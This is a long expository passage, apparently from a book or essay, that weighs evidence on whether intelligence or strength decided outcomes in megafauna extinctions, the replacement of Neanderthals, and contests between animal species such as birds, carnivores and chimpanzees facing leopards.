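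Researchers have also dated the declines from fungal spores. Some fungi grow on the dung of large plant-eaters, so fewer spores settle in lake mud when the animals become scarce. In eastern North America the spores declined about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before a sharp cold spell that some researchers had blamed for the extinctions. In north-eastern Australia they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was stable. The record is less clear in south-eastern Brazil and at one site in the Andes, where the decline overlapped with a shift to wetter conditions.

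Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues likewise reject climate as the cause in Australia in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (2016). But climate and people could also act in sequence. According to *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025), drying began the decline in the island's driest zone, while the arrival of farmers and herders began it in the wetter ones. The spread of farming and herding then wiped out the remaining large animals across the island.

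Overall, the evidence favours humans as the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, with climate contributing in some regions. Svenning and colleagues find little support for any major role for climate. That conclusion seems too strong for northern Eurasia, where the analysis by Sandom and colleagues, including Svenning, found a link between climate and the extinctions.

### Why large size became a weakness

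A large body protects an adult from most predators, but big mammals breed slowly. They have long pregnancies and long gaps between births, and they live at low densities. Their populations can survive this as long as few adults die early, so a predator that regularly kills adults can greatly reduce a population even if it kills only a few.

Suppose, for illustration, that a herd of 10,000 mammoths would grow by 6 per cent a year without hunting, but hunters kill 8 per cent a year. The herd shrinks by about 2 per cent a year, so after *t* years it numbers about 10,000 × 0.98^*t*, which falls to 100 after about 230 years. If hunters killed 5 per cent instead, the herd would grow. Either rate of hunting would barely slow the growth of a rabbit population that could double in a year.

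The decline would also be hard to notice. A hunter would find only 2 per cent fewer mammoths each year, although the herd would shrink by about 40 per cent over 25 years. Humans can drive a species to extinction over many generations without any generation intending to.

In real herds, survivors may breed faster when each has more food, and hunters may give up on a rare animal. Most predators also decline when their prey becomes scarce, which gives the prey a chance to recover. But people can live on plants and smaller game, so their numbers do not depend on mammoths, and they can still kill any mammoth they meet.

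These extinctions show a cruder kind of power than people now have over gorillas. When human interests conflicted with those of the mammoths, the humans prevailed. But the hunters could not count mammoths across a continent or stop distant bands from hunting them, so they probably could not have saved the species even if they had wanted to.

### The brains of the animals that died out

If intelligence protects a species, the mammals that survived should have had larger brains for their body size than those that died out. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, using 291 living species and 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Brains do not fossilise, so they measured the volume of the space inside the skull.

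The living species had brains 83 per cent larger on average than those of extinct species of the same body size. But related animals tend to have similar brains, and whole groups with small brains, such as the giant sloths and the largest marsupials, died out together. The gap fell to 53 per cent when the researchers allowed for differences between the main orders of mammals, and to 14 per cent when they accounted for the full family tree.

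Body size mattered much more than brain size. A model with body mass and the species' family tree accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size raised this to only 84 per cent. The second model was still clearly better by a standard measure that penalises extra variables, so brain size probably had a real but modest effect.

Geography may partly explain the link between small brains and extinction. Sloths, armadillos and large marsupials had small brains, but they also lived mainly in South America and Australia, where the animals had no experience of hominins. It is therefore hard to say whether small brains or inexperience did more harm. Most species of elephants and their relatives died out despite their large brains. Studies of living species have had conflicting results on whether a large brain lowers the risk of extinction.

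At most, then, intelligence helped some animals to survive people or a changing climate. It did not give them any power over people.

### Hominins and the carnivores of East Africa

Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, compared hominin brain size with the fossil record of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. Only nine of those species still live in the region. The lost species included sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters. The extinction rate of carnivores above 21 kg rose sharply over the period, while the rate for smaller ones stayed the same. Large carnivores depend on occasional kills of big prey, which hominins also wanted, whereas small ones eat many small animals.

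The researchers then tested which factors predicted the rising rate. Temperature, rainfall and shortage of water predicted it poorly. Average hominin brain volume, which grew from under 500 to about 1,500 cubic centimetres, predicted it well, but so did the loss of forest. The researchers could not separate the two using the fossils alone, because brain growth and forest loss were closely correlated (*R*² = 0.87).

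To separate the effects of hominins and forest loss, Faurby and colleagues looked at present-day Africa. Large species make up a smaller share of the carnivores there where human influence is greater, while forest cover has no consistent effect. When they applied these modern relationships to past climate and vegetation, they predicted almost no change in the share of large carnivores, but the fossils show a steady decline. North America's forests also shrank, but it had no hominins for almost all of this time, and the share of large species among its carnivores rose from about 35 to 42 per cent.

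This makes forest loss an unlikely cause but does not show that intelligence was the cause. Hominins with larger brains probably also had better tools, larger populations and bodies better suited to long-distance travel. Any of these could have harmed the carnivores, and the analysis did not measure them separately. The comparison with modern Africa is also indirect, because people today have guns, farms and livestock.

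Success in competing for meat may also have contributed to the growth of hominin brains. *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* presents evidence that hominins were reaching fresh carcasses before other carnivores 1.84 million years ago, and notes that brain growth coincided with heavy meat eating. Hominins that took more meat could have starved their competitors while feeding their own growing brains.

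Researchers also disagree about how hominins got meat. Faurby and colleagues suggest that the earliest hominins scavenged or drove predators from their kills, perhaps by waving thorny branches, and began hunting later. They base this on finding no sign that the link with brain size began only after stone tools appeared, but they call their support for this moderate. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* accepts the link with brain size but argues that early hominins hunted small and medium-sized animals instead of stealing kills.

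On either account, hominins could cause a stronger species to decline without winning fights against it. Carnivores continued to feed on hominins long after the decline began. *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* describes a human thigh bone from Morocco, about 500,000 years old, with carnivore tooth marks.

### Humans as predators today

People still kill large animals at unusually high rates. Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, compared 2,125 estimates of the share of a population that predators kill each year. Humans killed adult prey at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators. The ratio was highest for sea fish, and was nine for large land carnivores such as bears and lions (Bioscience Technology, 2015). Other predators mostly take the young, which a population can replace more easily than breeding adults.

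The comparison makes humans look more exceptional than they are. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *The unique ecology of human predators* objects that Darimont and colleagues compared humans with one predator species at a time, although many species may hunt the same fish. People take about 14 per cent of the weight of adult fish each year, according to Science News' *Seeing humans as superpredators*. If 20 other predator species each took 1 per cent, the typical one would take far less than people do, but together they would take more. The objection is weaker for lions and bears, because few other animals hunt the adults.

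In a University of Victoria release, Darimont blames "wickedly efficient killing technology", global economic systems and management that favours short-term gains, but he does not directly credit intelligence.

Wild animals seem to treat people as a greater danger than lions. For *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna* (2023), Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues placed automatic cameras and speakers at 21 waterholes in and around Kruger National Park for six weeks in the dry season. When an animal came within about 10 metres, the speaker played people talking calmly, lions snarling and growling, dogs barking, gunshots or, as a control, birdsong, all at the same volume.

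In 4,238 trials, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from the sound of lions, and they left the waterhole in 40 per cent less time. Of the 19 species or groups of species, 18 ran more often or left sooner when they heard people. The lions never ran from either sound.

When elephants heard lions, they sometimes bunched together and advanced, or attacked the loudspeaker. They never did this when they heard people, and they left the waterhole sooner. An adult elephant's strength helps it defend itself against lions, but not against people with weapons.

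Barking dogs and gunshots caused less alarm than people talking calmly. The animals may have learned that hunting with dogs, guns and snares always involves people. But fear is not a measure of power, and the experiment cannot show how animals reacted to people in the Ice Age. If fear of humans is partly learned or inherited from long exposure, African animals had much more opportunity to acquire it than the sloths of South America.

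### Intelligence, weapons and cooperation

The extinctions are strong evidence against the idea that physical strength decides which species prevails. They are weaker evidence that intelligence does, because no study has compared groups of hunters who differed in intelligence but had the same weapons, numbers and methods.

People in Australia may have harmed large animals by hunting them or by burning the vegetation they depended on. In the north-east, the animals declined after people arrived but before the vegetation changed. Sandom and colleagues take this as evidence that the loss of grazers altered the vegetation, which favours hunting over fire as the cause of the decline there.

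Early humans used spears and group hunting to kill animals much stronger than themselves. A spear let a hunter wound a mammoth from beyond the reach of its tusks, and a group could surround an animal that no one person could face alone. Body size also helped a little. Zanette and colleagues point out that people are at least as large as every savanna carnivore except the lion. As with the hunter's rifle, how much of this success is due to intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes what earlier generations worked out.

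Humans gained power over these animals, as over gorillas, long after they evolved large brains. Researchers used the genomes of 139 surviving large mammals to estimate their past numbers, and found that more than 90 per cent of the species had declined steeply, starting only between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. During that period people were spreading through Eurasia and into Australia. Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, had hunted big animals in Eurasia long before then, but mammoths and woolly rhinoceroses were still there when *Homo sapiens* arrived.

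## Modern humans and Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 until about 40,000 years ago. Their disappearance is a better test of the role of intelligence than the loss of the mammoths, because their brains were about as large as ours. If superior intelligence explains why only modern humans remain as a separate population, it must have come from something other than brain size.

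### Bodies, brains and tools

Neanderthals were on average shorter than the modern humans who replaced them but heavier for their height, with broad chests and thick limb bones. No Neanderthal muscle has survived, but their build suggests they were also stronger.

Neanderthals had heavier bodies than modern humans and probably had slightly smaller brains relative to body size. Their braincases were long and low, while those of living people are rounder. But the oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls are also long, and nobody knows how much the shape matters for thinking. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) note that comparisons of skulls and genes have produced no unequivocal evidence of a mental advantage for modern humans.

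The case for such an advantage therefore rests mostly on what the two groups left behind. Around the time Neanderthals disappeared and over the next ten thousand years, art became much more common in Europe, tools became more varied and complex, and population densities rose two- to tenfold in many places. Archaeologists used to attribute these changes to the arrival of a cleverer species. *Not by demography alone* (Currie and Meneganzin, 2022) explains why that view has become less accepted. Neanderthals made fewer personal ornaments than later modern humans did, but they made some before modern humans reached Europe, so they cannot simply have copied the idea.

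### When the two groups overlapped

The main expansion of modern humans out of Africa began about 70,000 to 60,000 years ago. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the overlap between modern humans and Neanderthals in that region to about 47,000 years ago. But the two groups may not have met everywhere. Radiocarbon dates for bone tools from Belgium suggest that Neanderthals had disappeared from there before modern humans arrived.

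Neanderthals disappeared at different times in different places. Currie and Meneganzin estimate that they coexisted with modern humans in Europe for 6,000 years or more, about 240 generations. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* dates the replacement of Neanderthals in most of Europe to about 42,000 to 40,000 years ago, but their disappearance from southern Iberia to perhaps 36,000 years ago.

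Such late dates are uncertain because recent carbon can contaminate old bones. A bone 45,000 years old keeps only about 0.4 per cent of its original carbon-14. If 1 per cent of the carbon in a sample is modern, the bone will appear roughly 10,000 years younger than it is.

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for the disappearance, and several of them could be true together.

| Explanation | Main assumptions | What would count against it |
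|---|---|---|
| Cultural advantage | The groups competed for the same resources, and modern humans had the richer culture | Similar tools and methods on both sides when modern humans spread |
| Migration and chance | Neither group had an advantage, but modern humans kept arriving from Africa | A replacement too fast or too steady for chance |
| Small populations | Neanderthals were few, and low numbers reduced their births | Large or well-connected Neanderthal populations |
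| Climate | Conditions became too harsh or unstable for Neanderthals | Neanderthal survival through similar conditions earlier |
| Absorption | The groups interbred repeatedly over thousands of years | Late Neanderthals without recent modern human ancestors |

Only the first requires modern humans to have been better at anything.

### Competition and culture

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) builds on the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe species competing for the same resources. In the simplest case, every modern human and Neanderthal uses the same amount of resources. The number of modern humans, *N*, then changes at the rate *rN*(1 − (*N* + *M*)/*K*), where *M* is the number of Neanderthals, *r* is the growth rate when resources are plentiful, and *K* is the number of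 modern humans the land could support without Neanderthals. Neanderthals follow the same equation with their own *K*.

Suppose a region can support 10,000 Neanderthals, or 12,000 modern humans because they have better tools. Whenever the combined population is between those numbers, modern humans increase and Neanderthals decline. Eventually only modern humans are left, even if they began as a small group.

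Gilpin and colleagues made the level of culture a variable in the model. A richer culture lets a population grow, and a larger population can support a richer culture, so the larger group has an advantage at first. According to Popular Archaeology, the model showed that a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population if the modern humans' cultural advantage was great enough.

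A group can have a cultural advantage without being more intelligent, since equally intelligent groups can differ in what they know, partly because they differ in size. Feldman told Stanford News (2016) that the model suggests modern humans did not necessarily need a genetic mutation that changed their brains.

The model shows what a cultural gap could do, but the archaeological evidence for a gap at the right time is weak. In the period before the replacement, the two groups left indistinguishable material cultures in the Levant, along the eastern Mediterranean. Kolodny and Feldman add that no clear trail of advanced culture leads from Africa through the Levant to Europe. The full range of new tools and art appeared in Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later. They suggest that the cultural burst in Europe may have resulted from the expansion and the meeting of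 the two groups, rather than causing the replacement. But stone tools are only part of a culture, and better clothing or wider alliances could have helped modern humans while leaving few traces.

### Migration and chance

Feldman also co-wrote the model that gives modern humans no advantage. Kolodny and Feldman place modern humans in Africa and Neanderthals in Europe and the Levant. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another takes over its territory, regardless of whether the bands are modern human or Neanderthal. Occasionally a band from Africa becomes a candidate to fill a vacant territory in Europe.

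If migration runs only out of Africa, Neanderthals always die out eventually, because later migrants can re-establish modern humans in Europe after they disappear there, but nobody can replace the last Neanderthals. Doubling the number of bands that Europe can support makes the process take about four times as long.

If Neanderthals can also move into Africa, either group may win, but the odds favor the larger group by roughly the square of the ratio between the two populations. With twice as many bands in Africa as in Europe, modern humans would win about four times out of five.

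Kolodny and Feldman compared the model with an overlap of 12,000 years. If Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, chance would be too slow to explain the replacement of Neanderthals only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years, or with a probability of 5 per cent or less per generation. Known rates for traditional societies range from 2 to 30 per cent, but these come from much larger, settled groups that depend heavily on farming. A shorter overlap would make chance a less plausible explanation.

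A group with a strong advantage should also advance steadily once established, whereas a group that spreads by chance may gain ground and then lose it. Some early modern humans in Europe seem to have left no descendants among later Europeans, including a woman who lived at Zlatý kůň in Czechia about 45,000 years ago and people who lived at Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria at about the same time. This is hard to reconcile with an overwhelming advantage, but these groups may have been too small for their failure to be much evidence against a moderate one.

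The model leaves its most important assumptions unexplained. If Africa held more people because modern humans got more food from the same land, the supposedly neutral model already gives them an advantage. Currie and Meneganzin object more generally that population size cannot be a separate explanation of an extinction, because it depends on competition and the environment. They also deny that researchers should prefer a demographic explanation by default.

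### Small populations

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans. They took birth and death rates mainly from recent hunter-gatherers and ran each simulation ten times, with each run covering 10,000 years.

Inbreeding alone was rarely enough to cause extinction. If Neanderthals carried as many harmful genes as modern humans do, only populations that started with 50 people were at risk, and the lowest estimate of the total Neanderthal population is 5,000.

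Allee effects, the difficulties that a population faces when it becomes too sparse, mattered more. People may struggle to find a mate or enough partners for a hunt. In the model, about a third of women give birth each year without Allee effects. In a population of *N* people, the share falls to ⅓ × *N*/(*N* + *A*), where *A* is the strength of the effect. With 1,000 people, every run ended in extinction when *A* reached 301, which lowers the share to about a quarter, or a child every four years instead of every three. Average birth intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the change is not extreme. But nobody has measured *A* for humans or Neanderthals, so the simulation shows only that Allee effects could have been enough to cause extinction.

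It is also unclear why Neanderthal populations, which had been small for about 400,000 years, disappeared just after modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population will eventually have a run of bad luck long enough to wipe it out, and that modern human bands may have cut Neanderthal groups off from one another. If they did, modern humans helped cause the extinction, but not through any superior ability.

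New DNA evidence makes a steady genetic decline among Neanderthals unlikely. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals found at ten sites in Belgium and France, all of whom lived less than about 52,500 years ago. The best-preserved genome, from an individual who lived about 45,000 years ago, lacks the long identical stretches of DNA found in children of close relatives. Harmful mutations were no more common in late Neanderthals than in earlier ones.

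Other Neanderthals were inbred. The parents of a woman from the Altai Mountains in Siberia were as closely related as half-siblings, and *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* interprets unusual bones from a Spanish cave as further evidence of inbreeding. The new genomes suggest that inbreeding was a problem for only some groups. They also suggest that groups in Belgium were larger or better connected than those in the Altai, but they do not rule out Allee effects, which can reduce births even when genes are healthy.

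### Climate and disease

Climate explanations are open to the same objection here as for the mammoths, because Neanderthals had already survived several hundred thousand years of slow and abrupt climate changes. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found that the area suitable for them stayed stable or grew even as their numbers fell. But the study ends about 10,000 years before they disappeared, so it cannot rule out a late climatic shock.

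Climate could also have affected how Neanderthals and modern humans competed. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that the two groups used similar habitats. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* links their coexistence to how many plant-eating animals the land could support. The last Neanderthals may have survived for a time in southern Iberia because it was too dry and poor in game to attract modern humans.

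New diseases are another possible cause, but a severe epidemic does not fit the dates well. *Living on the edge*, which also modelled Neanderthal births and deaths, found that a 10 per cent fall in infant survival would have wiped them out much faster than the archaeological record suggests. Neanderthals were also so thinly spread that an infection might have killed one group without reaching the next.

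### Absorption through interbreeding

Neanderthals did not vanish completely, because people of non-African descent carry some of their DNA. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, considered assimilation as well as replacement. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, examined whether interbreeding alone could explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. They assumed that small numbers of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities, that the modern human population was practically unlimited by comparison, and that neither group's genes gave an advantage. In their model, almost complete genetic replacement took 10,000 to 30,000 years.

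A simpler calculation shows why small numbers of newcomers can have this effect. If they replace 1 per cent of a community's genes in each generation, the original share after *n* generations is 0.99^*n*. After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, less than 2 per cent remains.

If this happened, late Neanderthals should have had modern human ancestors. Scientists now have DNA from the cell nucleus of 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none shows recent modern human ancestry. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for stretches of modern human DNA longer than 1 centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance. Recent interbreeding should have left several, but the longest possible stretch they found was 0.41 centimorgans.

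By contrast, all 13 sequenced modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. This difference may have arisen because children of mixed couples usually grew up in modern human groups, or because interbreeding affected only a few Neanderthal communities, none of which researchers have sampled. The new genomes are therefore strong evidence against gradual absorption in Belgium and France, but weaker evidence against it elsewhere.

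### Genes and brain development

If modern humans did think better, the cause might lie in the few genetic changes that separate them from Neanderthals. The best-known candidate is TKTL1, a gene whose protein differs between the two groups by one amino acid. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans* (2022), Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues tested both versions by adding them to the developing brains of mice and ferrets and by editing the gene in lab-grown human brain tissue. The modern version, but not the Neanderthal one, increased the number of basal radial glia, cells that produce neurons before birth.

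The experiments suggested that modern humans produce more neurons than Neanderthals did, particularly in the frontal lobe. In *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals*, a press release from MPI-CBG, the Dresden institute where the team worked, Huttner called it "tempting to speculate" that this had improved cognitive abilities.

*Comment on Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex* (Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri, 2023) disputes the argument because some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version of the gene. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues, 2025) reports 62 such people in UK Biobank, a database of about half a million volunteers. The five unrelated carriers with usable brain scans had frontal lobes of unremarkable size and thickness. The gene is on the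 X chromosome, of which men have only one copy, so any effect should be clearest in men. Four of the nine male carriers whose education the study compared had a college or university degree.

Molz and colleagues conclude that a dramatic effect is unlikely, but their sample is far too small to exclude a modest one. Carriers also have an otherwise modern genome, which might compensate for the older version. The same study checked 37 other protein changes that researchers had thought all living people share, and for 17 of them it found people who carry the older version. Researchers have proposed that a change in another gene, NOVA1, has a role in language, mainly because it slightly altered the calls of mice. UK Biobank has no speech or language tests that could check this in people.

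### Explaining the outcome

Neanderthals died out despite being stronger than modern humans, and their strength may have been partly a disadvantage, since a heavy body needs more food. It is much less clear whether modern humans survived because they were more intelligent. Kolodny and Feldman point out that many researchers assume, because Neanderthals disappeared, that modern humans must have had some advantage, and then look for what it was. It would be circular to infer from the disappearance that Neanderthals were less intelligent, and then use their lower intelligence to explain why they disappeared. The independent evidence from skulls, tools and genes has not established whether the two groups differed in intelligence.

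Any advantage modern humans had could have been small. *Living on the edge* found that a fall of less than 1.5 per cent in the survival of the youngest Neanderthal children would have led to extinction within 2,000 years. Slightly warmer clothing, more help with childcare or better planning of hunts could each have made that much difference, and of these only planning clearly involves intelligence.

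## Intelligence and dominance among other animals

Modern humans and Neanderthals may have been about equally intelligent, so we can learn little from them about the effects of a large difference in intelligence. Other animal species differ much more in intelligence. If intelligence generally brings dominance, the more intelligent species should tend to prevail over the less intelligent ones, even without human involvement. Most of the evidence concerns contests over food, and winning those takes much less power than deciding another species' fate.

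### Fights between birds

In the winter of 2016–17, volunteers across North America noted which bird species drove others away from their feeders. Miller (2017), in *Fighting over food unites the birds of North America*, combined the results into a continent-wide ranking. The volunteers recorded 7,653 such encounters, and the ranking covers 136 species, according to Haigh (2018), in *When 136 Bird Species Show Up at a Feeder, Which One Wins?* A computer program scored each species on its wins and losses, as a league can rank basketball teams that have never played each other. The wild turkey ranked highest and the Eurasian tree sparrow lowest.

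Body weight largely predicted a species' rank. Ravens are among the cleverest birds and ranked high, but they are also among the heaviest that visit feeders. Woodpeckers, warblers and hummingbirds ranked higher than their weight would suggest, and doves ranked lower. Miller credits the warblers' success to testosterone and their habit of defending winter territories, and the hummingbirds' to constant practice in fighting over flowers. Woodpeckers have heavy bills and strong claws. Bills seem to matter more generally, since *Both morphological and behavioral traits predict interspecific social dominance in birds* (Leighton, Lamour and colleagues, 2022) found that species with longer bills ranked higher than others of the same weight.

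A few dominance relationships between species do not fit any single ranking. House finches dominate purple finches, purple finches dominate dark-eyed juncos, and juncos dominate house finches. If a single trait, such as weight or intelligence, decided every contest, this circle could not occur.

*When David Beats Goliath* (Martin and Ghalambor, 2014) compiled 23,362 contests between 246 pairs of bird species. The contests involved vultures at carcasses, hummingbirds at nectar, and antbirds and woodcreepers catching prey that flees from swarms of army ants. The larger species won most of the contests in 201 pairs, or 82 per cent. Size mattered less between distant relatives. The smaller species dominated in only 2 of 27 pairs from the same genus, but in 18 of 62 pairs from different families.

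Martin and Ghalambor suggest that small species evolved ways to make up for their size, such as stronger legs and talons, faster acceleration and new ways of fighting. In other cases, larger species evolved traits that made them worse fighters, such as bodies specialised for climbing tree trunks. They do not name intelligence among these traits, though it might contribute to a new way of fighting.

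Neither study compared brains directly. Larger birds also tend to have larger brains in absolute terms, so intelligence could still play some role in the link between weight and dominance. But a fight over a seed lasts a few seconds, which leaves little time for planning. Having allies nearby seems to help more. *The effect of sociality on competitive interactions among birds* (Berberi, Miller and Dakin, 2022) found that birds of more social species won less often when alone but more often in a group.

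### Killing among carnivores

Carnivores often kill one another, sometimes to eat the victim and sometimes over food. *Interspecific Killing among Mammalian Carnivores* (Palomares and Caro, 1999), a survey of published reports, lists 97 pairs of species in which one had killed members of the other. In 26 of these pairs, only one species killed both the adults and the young of the other. That species was the larger one in 24 of the 26 pairs.

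A carnivore that hunts alone can safely attack only victims below a certain size. In south-western Spain, for example, lynxes kill foxes, mongooses and cats weighing 2 to 7 kg but leave badgers of 7 to 9 kg alone. For solitary killers, Palomares and Caro fitted the equation log *V* = −0.065 + 0.731 log *K*, where *K* is the killer's weight in kilograms and *V* is the weight of the heaviest species it kills. The equation predicts that a 50 kg hunter would kill other carnivores of up to about 15 kg. It accounts for about two-thirds of the variation but is based on only eight species.

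Hunting in groups lets animals kill much larger opponents. The heaviest victims of solitary species averaged about half the killer's weight, while those of group-living species averaged nearly four times the killer's weight and in one case reached 12 times. Wolf packs have killed adult black bears, and three coyotes once chased off a cougar. This cooperation takes some intelligence, but wolves can outnumber bears without being more intelligent than they are.

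Large size differences can also reduce killing, because the two species compete less for food. *Dietary partitioning of Australia's two marsupial hypercarnivores* puts the risk of killing highest when the larger predator is two to five times the size of the smaller, similar to the range Emiliano Donadio and Steven Buskirk proposed in 2006. Tasmanian devils and spotted-tailed quolls, the two marsupial predators in the study, differ by about this much. The study's researchers found significant amounts of quoll fur in only four samples of devil droppings, and some of it may have come from quolls that were already dead.

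Killing can affect a whole population. In one Serengeti study, lions, hyenas and leopards caused 68 per cent of young cheetah deaths, and cheetahs are scarcer where lions are common. Red foxes may have wiped out some island populations of the smaller Arctic fox. In such cases one species comes close to deciding another's fate, but only locally, and Palomares and Caro attribute this to size and competition rather than to any difference in intelligence.

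### Chimpanzees and leopards

Chimpanzees use tools, cooperate and defend one another, but leopards kill them. In *The Effects of Leopard Predation on Grouping Patterns in Forest Chimpanzees*, Boesch (1991) estimated that leopards caused 39 per cent of deaths over five years in a community of about 60 chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, which would make leopards the leading cause of death.

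The estimate rests on four deaths over five years that Boesch confidently attributed to leopards. About 43 chimpanzees usually ranged within earshot of one another, so the recorded death rate was 4 ÷ 43 ÷ 5, or about 0.019 per chimpanzee a year. Boesch multiplied this by 2.78, because his team watched the chimpanzees for only 36 per cent of daylight hours, and by 1.08, because the observers might have scared some leopards away. The result, about 0.055, implies 16 or 17 deaths in a community of 60 over five years. One more or one fewer recorded death would have changed that total by about four.

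Boesch also considered whether a single leopard had learned to hunt chimpanzees. All the attacks he could locate happened within about 4 square kilometres of the community's 27-square-kilometre range, and six of the nine attacks that caused wounds or death came in the last 20 months. *First report of a leopard (Panthera pardus)–bonobo (Pan paniscus) encounter* later attributed almost 40 per cent of adult deaths in some populations to leopards, but Boesch's total included infants and juveniles.

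The chimpanzees also fought back. The researchers saw them chase leopards away nine times. In March 1989 a group trapped a leopard in a narrow hole under a fallen tree. Over the next two hours, chimpanzees picked up pieces of branch seven times and tried to hit or stab it, but they apparently failed to hurt it. The leopard left the hole 11 minutes after they had gone.

Cooperation helped less against an ambush. A leopard could kill a chimpanzee with one bite before others arrived, and loud groups were probably easier to find. Boesch thought chimpanzees might teach leopards to fear them by using weapons regularly. As it was, he could not rule out that the leopards had the advantage.

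Evidence from elsewhere in Africa suggests that Taï is not unique. *A leopard ate a chimpanzee* (Nakazawa, Hanamura and colleagues, 2013) reports that one of 142 leopard droppings collected in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains contained the bones of an adult female chimpanzee. The researchers couldn't tell whether the leopard had killed her or found her dead. At Lopé in Gabon, 6 of 196 droppings contained gorilla bones and 4 contained chimpanzee bones. At several chimpanzee research sites in East Africa, nobody has found signs of leopards for a decade or more, so the safety of the chimpanzees there may have nothing to do with their ability to defend themselves.

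Chimpanzees sometimes prevail over a stronger species by attacking in groups. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* reports two attacks in Gabon's Loango National Park in which groups of chimpanzees killed infant gorillas. But killing infants does not amount to controlling a species, and the two species still live side by side in parts of Africa.

### Measuring brains across species

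Intelligence might help an animal not only win fights but also find new foods, avoid new dangers or settle in an unfamiliar place. To study these benefits across hundreds of species, biologists usually compare brain sizes, which requires two corrections.

The first correction is for body size. Heavier species have larger brains, but not in proportion to their weight, so a simple ratio of brain weight to body weight would overrate small animals. Researchers instead plot the logarithm of brain weight against the logarithm of body weight and fit a line. A species' relative brain size is its distance above or below that line. If the line predicts a 40 g brain for an animal's weight and its brain weighs 50 g, the brain is 25 per cent larger than expected.

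The second correction is for shared ancestry. Suppose 20 species of parrot settle successfully in new countries and 20 species of pigeon fail. Parrots inherited their large brains from common ancestors, along with strong bills and many other traits, so the 40 species may provide little more than a single comparison, not 40 separate tests of whether large brains help. Phylogenetic generalised least squares corrects for this by using the family tree to estimate how similar each pair of species should be, so that close relatives don't count as fully independent evidence. Among the mammals that died out after humans spread across the world, a correction of this kind greatly reduced the apparent advantage of large brains.

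Even with both corrections, brain size is an imperfect measure of intelligence. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review, reports that in a comparison of 39 carnivore species, those with larger relative brains solved more problems, but it calls the link between brain size and mental ability highly controversial. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* found that neither relative nor absolute brain size predicted how well lemurs did on a social task.

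### Settling in new places

People have introduced many species outside their natural range, but only some have established lasting populations. Daniel Sol and colleagues found that birds and mammals were more likely to succeed if they had large brains for their size. In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) found the same among amphibians and reptiles in all of the world's seven biogeographic regions except Australasia.

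The advantage does not appear in every study. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no sign that parrots with larger relative brains were more likely to establish breeding populations in the United States. The only factor that mattered was how long ago people had introduced them. *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds* found no significant link between relative brain size and urban living in seven European cities. Birds common in the surrounding countryside were also likely to live in the city.

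Birds that reached remote islands without human help did not start out with unusually large brains either. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* reconstructed the brain sizes of ancestral birds and found no difference between those that colonised islands and those that stayed on the mainland. Island birds have larger brains today, but they seem to have evolved them mostly after arriving. Large brains may therefore help an animal live in a new place more than they help it get there.

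An experiment with guppies comes closer to isolating the effect of brain size. Researchers bred some lines of fish for large brains and others for small ones, then exposed them to predators. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent longer on average than small-brained females, while large-brained males survived no longer than small-brained males. The difference between the sexes was uncertain, but the experiment suggests that a larger brain can sometimes help an animal avoid being eaten.

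A species can establish a population without dominating the species already there. Parrots that nest in Florida, for example, may have no power over the local birds, and they probably got there because people bought them as pets.

### Large brains and the risk of extinction

Eric Abelson reported in 2016 that living mammals with larger brains for their body size were more likely to be endangered, especially if they had small bodies. In the same year, Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that large brains indirectly made mammals more vulnerable to extinction, because species with large brains have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, so they recover more slowly from losses.

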